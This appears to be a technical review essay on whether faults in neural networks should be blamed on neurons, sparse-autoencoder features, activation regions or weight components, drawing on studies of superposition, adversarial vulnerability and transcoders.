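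Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. They also tested the opposite direction and found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as large in the one without adversarial training.

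Vulnerability depended on how the networks arranged their features as well as on the amount of superposition. It dropped when they arranged features in opposite pairs, presumably because each feature then overlaps with only one other, which leaves an attacker few overlaps to combine. This fits the view that the fault lies in how features are arranged relative to each other.

The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Nobody knows its true features, so Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on its activations and took a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. Versions with more adversarial training had lower errors. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of an explanation other than less superposition, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not those directions overlap. A strong attack also raised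 the number of active dictionary features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks work by slightly changing many features at once, although an SAE might also use more features for any input unlike those it was trained on.

### Removing the overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, set up a task in which they could control the overlap and knew the right answer even after an attack. Each input is a list of numbers in k blocks, one for each class, and the correct class is the block with the largest sum. The network squeezes the list through m dimensions with a matrix W_e and then scores class c by its direction w_c. The best small change for turning class a into class b is proportional to

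W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

so it alters the evidence for an unrelated class whenever that class's direction overlaps with w_b − w_a. Actual attacks matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker support than it sounds. The attacks follow the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two scores is exactly this expression, with or without superposition.

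The controls are more convincing. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they kept one class perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. They also tested whether attacks designed for one network worked on another. The attacks worked 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and each network had arranged its features differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data had forced nearly the same arrangement on all the networks. Two networks with the same arrangement share a weakness even if their neurons have nothing in common, because rotating all the directions together does not change the angles between them.

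Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final classification in vision transformers, a type of image classifier. They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 for a layer of two dimensions and 0.16 for a layer of ten. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the classifiers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat across layer widths. Overlap in earlier layers may be the cause, or it may be something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

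If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a measure based on SAEs. They calculate each dictionary feature's share p_i of the total activation, and then an effective number of features

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy networks, where the true value is known, the measure had a 0.94 correlation with that value.

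Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some cases and lowered it in others. Networks that had to distinguish only two classes ended up with up to twice as many, while those with ten classes lost up to 60%. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers.

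This contradicts a simple reading of Gorton and Lewis, although both results could be right. Their ResNet18 was trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues found that hard tasks lead networks to learn fewer features. The two studies also measure different things, and neither measures the overlaps directly. A network with more features could still be safer if they were better arranged. Settling this would require changing the overlaps inside an ordinary trained network without changing much else, and then attacking it. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do this. Even a clear result would concern attacks, which search for collisions that ordinary inputs may rarely produce.

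The weights of a network's neurons set its angles and thresholds, so a repair that changes an angle has to change some neurons too. SHARPEN made classifiers much harder to fool by changing selected neurons, but its success doesn't by itself show that these errors belong to neurons.

### Paths through the network

If single units are too small, a method can score larger ones. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) object that DeepFault ignores how a problem in one neuron spreads to the neurons after it. Their method, NP-SBFL, scores chains of neurons that run from layer to layer.

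NP-SBFL finds chains of neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's answer and works backwards. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with relevance 6 that receives contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. NP-SBFL links the most relevant neurons in each layer into paths and scores how suspicious each path is with formulas such as Tarantula and Ochiai. Hashemifar and colleagues alter images to activate the suspicious path one layer at a time, while keeping its earlier neurons active.

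They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. But with ordinary gradient ascent instead of the layer-by-layer procedure, the rate was only 60.61%. The advantage therefore seems to come at least partly from a better way of exciting neurons, rather than from paths being the right thing to blame.

A path also includes the mixed neurons it runs through, and no single path captures the fault in the three-feature layer. One path goes from neuron 1 to the readout of feature 1, and another goes from neuron 2 to the readout of feature 3. Both also work on inputs that the network gets right. The fault comes from two paths being active at the same time, so scoring each path separately misses it.

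### Regions of activation space

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposes a unit that does capture combinations. It begins with a weakness of directions. If a vector's direction determines its meaning and its length only the intensity, multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number shouldn't change what they represent. In practice it can, because some later neurons cross their thresholds. When the researchers scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier labeled it a cheetah.

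Each ReLU neuron divides its input space into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Many neurons together divide the space into regions called polytopes. Inside a polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the whole network acts as a linear function plus a constant. A string of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on identifies the polytope.

In the three-feature layer, the three readouts are ReLU neurons. Feature 1 alone gives the string 100 and feature 3 alone gives 001, but the two together give 101. The failures therefore have their own region, which no single neuron or feature direction defines. A repair can be exact in that region. If r_1 and r_3 are the readouts and feature 2 is absent, the true strength of feature 1 is (4r_1 + 2r_3)/3, which equals 1 when both readouts are 1/2.

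The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which makes regions hard to use for locating faults. A hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ different strings, so two failing tests in a large network will seldom fall in the same region, and an investigator would learn almost nothing from counting failures by region. The investigator could group neighbouring regions, which tend to behave alike, but would then have to decide where each group ends. The paper acknowledges that polytopes are "far more difficult to reason about than directions".

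### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights instead of the activations. Training stores what a network learns in its weights, so *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes them as a natural place to look for the network's mechanisms. The first method of this kind, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component is as simple as possible, and only a few are needed on any one input.

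Later versions write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Component c reads its input along the direction v_c and writes its output along u_c, and Δ is whatever the components leave out. The method can use more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can in principle handle features in superposition.

A second model estimates how important each component is on the current input, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each component by some number between g_c and 1, so that it can remove an unimportant component wholly or partly but must leave an essential one alone. Training minimizes

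D(original output, output with the reduced components) + λ Σ g_c^p

where D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ and p control how strongly training favours few important components. Further terms keep Δ small and favour components that matter on few inputs.

The methods differ mainly in how they choose what to remove. The original method estimates each component's importance from gradients, keeps the top few and requires them to reproduce the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) learns the importance values instead, and tests them by removing random amounts of the components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces VPD, which also searches for the most damaging removal that the importance values allow. This stricter test matters when two components cancel each other out. Both look unimportant because removing them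 together leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one would reveal the other's effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They split the rest into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were ever in use, with an average of 205 in use at each token. The decomposition isn't fully faithful to the model. With random removals, it predicts text about as well as the original model did after 27% of its training. D was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging removal and 25 after 160 steps, so the search could still severely damage the model by removing supposedly unimportant components. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable.

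The largest model any of these methods has been applied to is Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, and the method was applied to only one of its weight matrices. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each component to a feature of the activations, so that the component is active only when the feature is. They train the components to reproduce the output of that one matrix instead of the whole model's output. In a test on a matrix from the smaller Gemma-2-2B, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five text examples. It was right 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. They dropped VPD's removal tests, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Their components are easier to interpret partly because each comes with a feature, so the method moves back towards blaming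 features.

Even a perfect decomposition might not contain the fault in the three-feature layer as a component. One component correctly writes feature 3 along w_3 and another correctly reads feature 1 along w_1, so the fault is in the connection between them. Cao and colleagues score such connections by multiplying the overlap of the two directions by how strongly the components are active together. That would find the −1/2 and useful connections alike. Shi and colleagues describe a one-layer language model studied by Olah and colleagues. For the feature examined, intended connections and interference were of similar size, so size alone couldn't separate them. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can tell the two apart in a network where the interference is known. Parameter decomposition also assumes that mechanisms add up linearly in the weights,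 which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* treats as an open question for networks larger than toy ones.

### The engineer's reply

An engineer might answer that a unit is useless for repair if nobody can name or edit it. A neuron has a number and a row of weights, and a dictionary feature has example texts and a direction, but a polytope has only a string of ones and zeros and perhaps a single test input. An overlap between two directions is easy to name in a layer with three features. In a real network, somebody must first know both directions, and changing the angle between them disturbs other angles.

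This objection is strong against polytopes but weaker against components of the weights, because people can edit those components. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues changed how their small model predicts emotions by rewriting some of its components by hand. Cao and colleagues also report that editing components can change a model's behaviour. Neither group repaired an interference fault.

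The objection also doesn't show that the fault belongs to a single neuron or feature. An engineer who believes it does may remove feature 3, see the test for feature 1 pass and ship a network that can no longer detect feature 3. An engineer who knows that the failure requires both features can test them separately and together, collect more inputs that contain both, and continue training on those. This training can repair the fault by moving the two feature directions apart, without anyone having to find them. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, features that regularly occurred in pairs ended up perpendicular to each other. The engineer would still have to check whether other pairs had moved closer together.

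## How mixed neurons are in practice

Much of the case against neurons depends on how mixed they are in trained networks, and researchers have disagreed about that for more than a decade. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron of an image classifier, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. In both cases the images seemed to have something in common, so they concluded that neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons.

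*Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion using a stricter test. They compared the parts of an image where a unit was most active with hand-drawn outlines of objects, materials and textures, and counted the units that matched a labelled concept. Far fewer units matched after they rotated the layer's axes at random. Apparently, a random direction can look meaningful to someone browsing images and still be worse than a neuron at picking out a particular concept.

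Both studies looked at what excites a neuron most. Recent work on language models suggests that this is where neurons look cleanest.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The hundredfold gap that Arora and colleagues found between hidden activations and block outputs comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons in its MLP blocks. The model has to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The researchers look for a small set of neurons, called a circuit, that does this on its own when they mean-ablate all the others. They score a circuit C by its faithfulness:

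faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron ablated. If the whole model prefers "have" by 5 points, the ablated model by 1 and the circuit by 4.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. The researchers also do the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit is complete, almost none of the preference should remain.

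Choosing the neurons requires estimating how much each one contributes. Marks and colleagues estimated this by averaging a derivative over ten points. With that method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. The difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP (relevance patching), which their group and Jafari's developed at about the same time.

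RelP also multiplies each neuron's activation by a derivative, but first it replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same result on the current input. Llama's neurons, for example, use the function SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x). At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The true derivative is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which overstates the output by almost a quarter. RelP treats the sigmoid as the constant 0.88 and gets 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, the correct output. It also treats the divisor in the normalization step and the attention weights as constants.

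Because the neurons are gated, they need one more correction. Suppose the gate contributes 1.76 and the second projection 3, so the neuron's activation is 5.28. Multiplying each factor by its derivative gives each a contribution of 5.28. The total is 10.56, twice the activation, so RelP halves the derivative wherever the network multiplies two such factors. With this rule, the contributions add up correctly from layer to layer, and one backward pass is enough instead of ten.

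With RelP, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, gave nearly perfect results on both tests, matching SAE features. Neurons also did well in two Gemma 2 models and when the researchers used single sentences instead of matched pairs.

They then asked an instruction-tuned version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, RelP picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group changed the answer from the capital to the state. But changing the "state" group didn't alter the model's top answer. The researchers had also excluded 12 other neurons by hand.

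These results counter the objection that behaviour is spread over too many neurons to blame any of them, but they don't show that each of the 200 neurons has only one function. The test sentences cover only agreement, so they wouldn't reveal whether the same neurons also help with recipes or French dates. A small circuit can consist entirely of mixed neurons, as in the toy network where each of ten features used only two of the five neurons but shared both with other features. A repair tool would have fewer neurons to search, but each one could still have other functions.

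### Which neurons SHIFT tested

The agreement results also affect the best-known experiment in favour of directions, in which ablating 55 neurons repaired a biased classifier much less well than ablating 55 dictionary features. For the neuron version, Marks and colleagues replaced the features of their SAEs with neurons. The SAEs covered the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, which implies that the "neurons" were coordinates of those three vectors, none of which has a privileged basis. The comparison apparently left out the MLPs' hidden activations, which are neurons in the usual sense.

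If so, the experiment shows that dictionary features are better than more or less arbitrary coordinates, which people who blame neurons could accept. The same applies to the study's findings that people rated features as much more interpretable than neurons and that hardly any of the classifier's neurons made sense.

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement part of the study on hidden activations, but not the profession task. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, while Arora and colleagues needed 200 to explain nearly all of it in Llama. These two numbers aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but the hundredfold gap compares results from the same model.

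Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to repeating it. They treated a layer's neurons as a ready-made dictionary, with the activation as a feature's strength and the outgoing weights as its direction. They tested these neurons with SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, in five models including Pythia-70M. One of its tests uses the SHIFT data to measure how well a method can separate two correlated properties, such as gender and profession. Neurons and SAEs scored in a similar range on this test and the others. But Ye and colleagues found this test's scores highly unstable and advise treating them as supplementary. The test is also automatic, so it leaves out the step in which a person decides which units the classifier shouldn't use.

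A fair rerun of SHIFT would use RelP to choose neurons from the hidden activations of Pythia-70M, then show people the passages that activate each one most. It would also test different numbers of neurons and retrain the classifier afterwards, as the version with dictionary features did.

### Why similar scores can mislead

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have at most a small advantage over neurons. One of their tests measures how accurately a classifier can detect properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations of a few units. They ran it on all neurons, on only the ten most active neurons at each token, and on an untrained network with random weights.

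| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | – |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Untrained network | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The last row is the most informative because an untrained network, which can't have learned any features, scores slightly better than the ten most active neurons of a trained one. A test that a random network nearly passes is a poor measure of how clean neurons are, so the similar scores are weak evidence for either side.

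Neurons also got a perfect score on a test of whether a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is split over several units. But the untrained networks scored almost as well, and better than the SAEs. The manual inspection is more convincing. The researchers found units with a recognisable concept almost as easily among neurons as among SAE features.

In Gemma 2 2B, keeping only the ten most active neurons leaves out most of the layer's output, which comes from neurons that are less active at the time. The ten neurons account for 16% of the variance in that output, compared with 70% for the SAE.

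### Clean at the top, mixed below

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, directly measure how a neuron's meaning depends on how active it is. They show a language model ten passages that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, then ask which unit an additional passage belongs to. This should be easy if a unit responds to one thing, but if it responds to several, its ten passages will have little in common and the additional one may resemble none of them.

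Neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the top of each unit's range, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, one neuron's strongest activations are all on words such as "apologies" and "apologize". Somebody who saw only those passages would call it an apology neuron, whatever it does at lower activations.

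Part of the apparent mixing disappears when positive and negative activations are separated. A gated neuron's activation is σ(g_i) u_i, where g_i and u_i are the products of the input with the neuron's rows of W_gate and W_up. When the neuron is strongly active, g_i is usually positive, but u_i can have either sign. The activation then responds most to the input along the sum of the two rows if u_i is positive, and along the W_up row minus the W_gate row if u_i is negative. These two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the neuron is effectively two detectors that share one outgoing vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski count them separately.

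A suspiciousness score with a low threshold counts activity from the mixed part of a neuron's range, and one that ignores the sign adds up two detectors that may be unrelated. Counting only strong activations, separately for each sign, should give a cleaner score, but the tool would miss a fault that works through many weak activations.

When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three mixed neurons in one of its layers are active, and none responds only to red. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and do respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that dictionaries like this one can sometimes separate concepts that neurons mix.

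### Word pairs

The clearest evidence of mixing comes from fixed phrases such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test by Gurnee and colleagues to 1,500 two-word phrases. A classifier using eight neurons from one of the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B could distinguish the phrases from near misses with a score of at least 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. They then took the best single unit for each phrase and checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage of web text that most activated that unit.

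| Units | Phrases found in the top passage |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary transcoder features | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder trained at several sizes at once | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in its experts | 20.1% |

A neuron that seemed to detect a phrase nearly always responded more strongly to something else. As in the original test, the classifier could still detect the phrases because it only had to distinguish them from near misses.

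The dictionaries' success rates range from 2.6% to 75.6%. The two Qwen transcoders detect phrases about equally well on the classifier test, so Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference in their success rates more to the training method than to feature quality. For someone looking for a fault in a rare phrase, an ordinary dictionary may be hardly better than neurons.

The last row comes from a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLP blocks (experts) in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Its experts have about 90,000 neurons per layer in total, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. A fifth of the phrases get a matching neuron in this model, which fits the idea that a shortage of neurons causes mixing. But the models also differ in training and size, so the comparison isn't controlled.

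### Dictionary features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features in 13 publicly available transcoders nearly copy a neuron. They call a dictionary feature a neuron feature if its incoming and outgoing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to those of the same neuron. A dictionary can learn any direction, so it should learn other directions if neurons are a poor way of dividing up a layer.

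The table shows seven of the 13 transcoders, including the largest model and, among those with one transcoder per layer, the highest and lowest shares of late-layer activity. "Early" and "late" are the first and second halves of each model's layers.

| Transcoder for | Share of dictionary, late | Share of activity, early | Share of activity, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (sparser version) | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
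| Gemma 3 4B (less sparse version) | 11.2% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

In late layers, neuron features account for more than half of all activity in seven of the 13 transcoders. They are a small part of most dictionaries but are active more than ten times as often as other features. This also helps explain why Ye and colleagues, who counted features regardless of how often they were active, found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons.

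The pattern is less regular in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are almost absent at the start and become common about halfway through. Depending on the transcoder, though, they account for an average of 10 to 46% of activity in early layers, and in two of the 13 transcoders their share is lower in late layers than in early ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more mixed, which would agree with the results on word pairs.

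A neuron feature usually doesn't behave exactly like its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it is typically active about a third as often, as expected if the dictionary captures only the clean, upper part of the neuron's activation range.

The copied neurons are only partial evidence for blaming neurons. A block's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so copying the busiest ones is an easy way for a transcoder to reproduce it, whether or not each has a single meaning. The copies therefore show that individual neurons account for much of what the block does, but not that those neurons respond to only one thing. The sorting test is better evidence of single meanings, but it supports them only at the top of the range.

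Two case studies connect the copies to particular behaviours. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. In Gemma 3 4B, they examined the eight features that most clearly track position within a line of text, which the model needs to predict line breaks. Seven of the eight closely followed a single neuron.

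### Seeds and starting points

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the features that don't copy neurons may have little to do with the block's computation. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, and looked for features that appeared in both.

The results depend on the type of transcoder. In a TopK transcoder, only the k strongest features are active at each token. With 262,144 features, about 21,000 appeared in both runs, and most of those were neuron features. Enlarging the dictionary to a million features raised the number only to about 22,000, close to the 20,480 signed neurons in the layer. In a JumpReLU transcoder, where each feature has its own learned threshold, about 67,000 features appeared in both runs, but only about 13,000 in the dictionary matched neurons. At least 54,000 features were therefore stable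 without being copies of neurons, and the study does not explain them. Most of the 13 public transcoders are JumpReLU transcoders, so the claim that only neuron features are stable is too strong.

In the TopK transcoder, the two kinds of feature also differed in how far training moved them from their random starting directions. Those that don't match neurons stayed fairly close, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while those that match neurons moved to entirely new directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features of both kinds moved a long way.

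The researchers also tried starting training from the neurons' directions. The share of features with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's incoming direction then rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same error faster. How many of a dictionary's features match neurons therefore depends partly on where training begins. If a dictionary can fit the layer equally well whether or not most of its features match neurons, its fit can't show how mixed the neurons are.

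Another test compares Jacobians, which are tables showing how a small change in each input coordinate would change each output coordinate. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real block's. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. This is good evidence that neuron features account for most of the transcoder's accuracy on small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test large changes such as ablations, which matter more for repair.

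Finally, they replaced MLP blocks with their most active neurons and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. The predictions were poor without correction. When they trained a matrix to adjust each block's output, the predictions became closer to the original than those of models with transcoders, although the neurons still reproduced the block's output less accurately than transcoders did. The matrix may give the neurons an unfair advantage, because they trained it directly to match the original predictions. In another comparison, which traces how units contribute to an answer, some transcoders still accounted for more of the answer than neurons did at practical sizes.

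These findings come from models with 1 to 27 billion weights, tested mostly with English text and automatic judges, and without systematic evaluation by people. The evidence best supports the view that late-layer neurons are often clean when strongly active but mixed when weakly active, and that early-layer neurons match rare phrases poorly. Someone deciding whether to blame a neuron would need to know its layer and how active it was when the model failed.

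### Smaller networks and controllers

Most of the repair tools described earlier work on networks much smaller than language models, and the results may not carry over. Toy models predict superposition when a network has to handle a huge number of rare features, which is true of language models but may not be true of a network that recognises ten digits.

Image classifiers are the best understood of the alternatives. *Network Dissection* found many units that match a concept, but a unit that matches one concept may also respond to others. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of effective features per neuron for a ResNet-18. This number measures how crowded a layer is, but a repair tool can't use it to identify which neurons are mixed.

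Each network in ACAS Xu, a common benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, has 300 hidden neurons and takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Every input includes all five numbers, so the inputs aren't sparse. The network could still compute sparse features from them, such as "the other aircraft is close and straight ahead".

Alternatively, the network's neurons may not represent separate features, and the network could be combining the boundaries at which they switch on and off to approximate a complicated function. The question of how many concepts one of these neurons mixes might then have no useful answer. A repair could still cause unintended harm, because changing a neuron's outgoing weights can change the network's advice in every situation in which that neuron is active.

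Robot policies are closer to language models in size and design. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compare seven policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They name polysemanticity as one reason the policies' internal features are hard to compare, and train SAEs on the policies to get around it. They then sort the dictionary features into those that respond to one memorized situation, those that react to the current scene and those that predict what comes next. The method assumes that neurons are mixed, but it can't show how mixed they are because the classification describes dictionary features.

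### An experiment that could decide

Most of the evidence so far describes what activates a neuron, but collateral damage depends on what the network uses the neuron for. A direct test would ablate a neuron on a large and varied set of inputs and work out where the damage falls. If ΔL is the change in the network's error on one input, the purity of a neuron could be

purity = Σ |ΔL| on inputs with its main feature / Σ |ΔL| on all inputs

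Suppose ablating a neuron changes the error by 100 in total, and 95 of that falls on French text. The purity is then 0.95, and one could reasonably attribute a fault in French to that neuron. If only 20 of the 100 falls on French, ablating the neuron would mostly damage other text, even if French text activates it most.

The experiment should test the neurons that a localization tool ranks highest for real faults, since these may be more or less mixed than average. It should test dictionary features and random directions in the same way. Each intervention should change the layer's output by the same amount, because small changes may seem harmless whatever the unit is. The inputs would have to cover the neuron's whole range, and the experimenters would have to define its main feature before looking at the damage. For a controller, regions of the input space could replace features.

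If highly ranked neurons were about as pure as dictionary features, mixing would be a weak reason to prefer directions over neurons. If they were much less pure, repairs to neurons would need a way to preserve what else those neurons do. Running the experiment on a language model, an image classifier and a collision-avoidance network would also show whether the result is the same for all three.

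## Whether dictionary features belong to the network or to the tool

Comparing neurons with dictionary features only makes sense if there is a definite feature to test. Neurons are part of the network, but a second sparse autoencoder trained on the same network might not contain a feature that the first one found. If the two dictionaries lead researchers to blame different features for the same fault, it isn't obvious that either feature is part of the network.

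### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on a block of Llama 3 8B.

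Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features without a partner. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no partner in any of the other eight. These features can still look sensible; one, for example, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Somebody could read its example passages, find them coherent and blame a fault on a feature that another training run wouldn't produce.

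These figures count every feature equally, which probably exaggerates the problem for faults with large effects. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared in other runs. The average was about 75%, with many features reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to offset their lower activity.

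However, the unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments much more often. A fault that involves something rare is therefore more likely to be traced to a feature that appears with some seeds but not others.

Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same thing. If a network uses a plane and nothing in the data favours particular axes, each SAE will learn its own axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same subspace. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, so blaming the whole subspace would be far too broad to locate a fault. A shared plane within it would be more useful, if investigators could find one.

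Two dictionaries can even name culprits that don't match and both be partly right. Suppose that a fault comes from the direction w, and that each dictionary has a feature that points mostly along it:

d_1 = 0.8w + 0.6u_1 and d_2 = 0.8w + 0.6u_2

The directions u_1 and u_2 are perpendicular to w and to each other, and all directions have length one. The cosine similarity between d_1 and d_2 is 0.8², or 0.64, so by the 0.7 rule they are different features. Yet projecting out either one reduces the readout of w from 1 to 0.36, which may be enough to stop the failures. The average of the two is a better candidate for the cause of the failures than either one, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to w. The average of ten such features would reach 0.97, because averaging shrinks the parts specific to each training run.

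### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing a dictionary's size changes its features more systematically. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives "canonical" units, which are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they added features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. Many features improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller dictionary had been missing something, and many others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already represented.

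To test whether features break down further, researchers trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. The new SAE represented each direction with about four components on average, and accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into components for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

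Leask and colleagues use an example to explain why training can favour combined features. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature. If the network fails on everything blue, an investigator using the smaller dictionary will blame "blue", while one using the larger dictionary will blame "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", even though the fault is the same.

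The division still affects suspiciousness scores. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Suppose a model fails 60 of 1,000 tests, all 60 failures involve base64, and each failure activates exactly one of the three narrower features. The larger dictionary also has a harmless feature for computer code, which is active on all 60 failures and on 60 passed tests.

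| Feature | Active on failed tests (of 60) | Active on passed tests (of 940) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64, before splitting | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each of the three narrower features | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Computer code | 60 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

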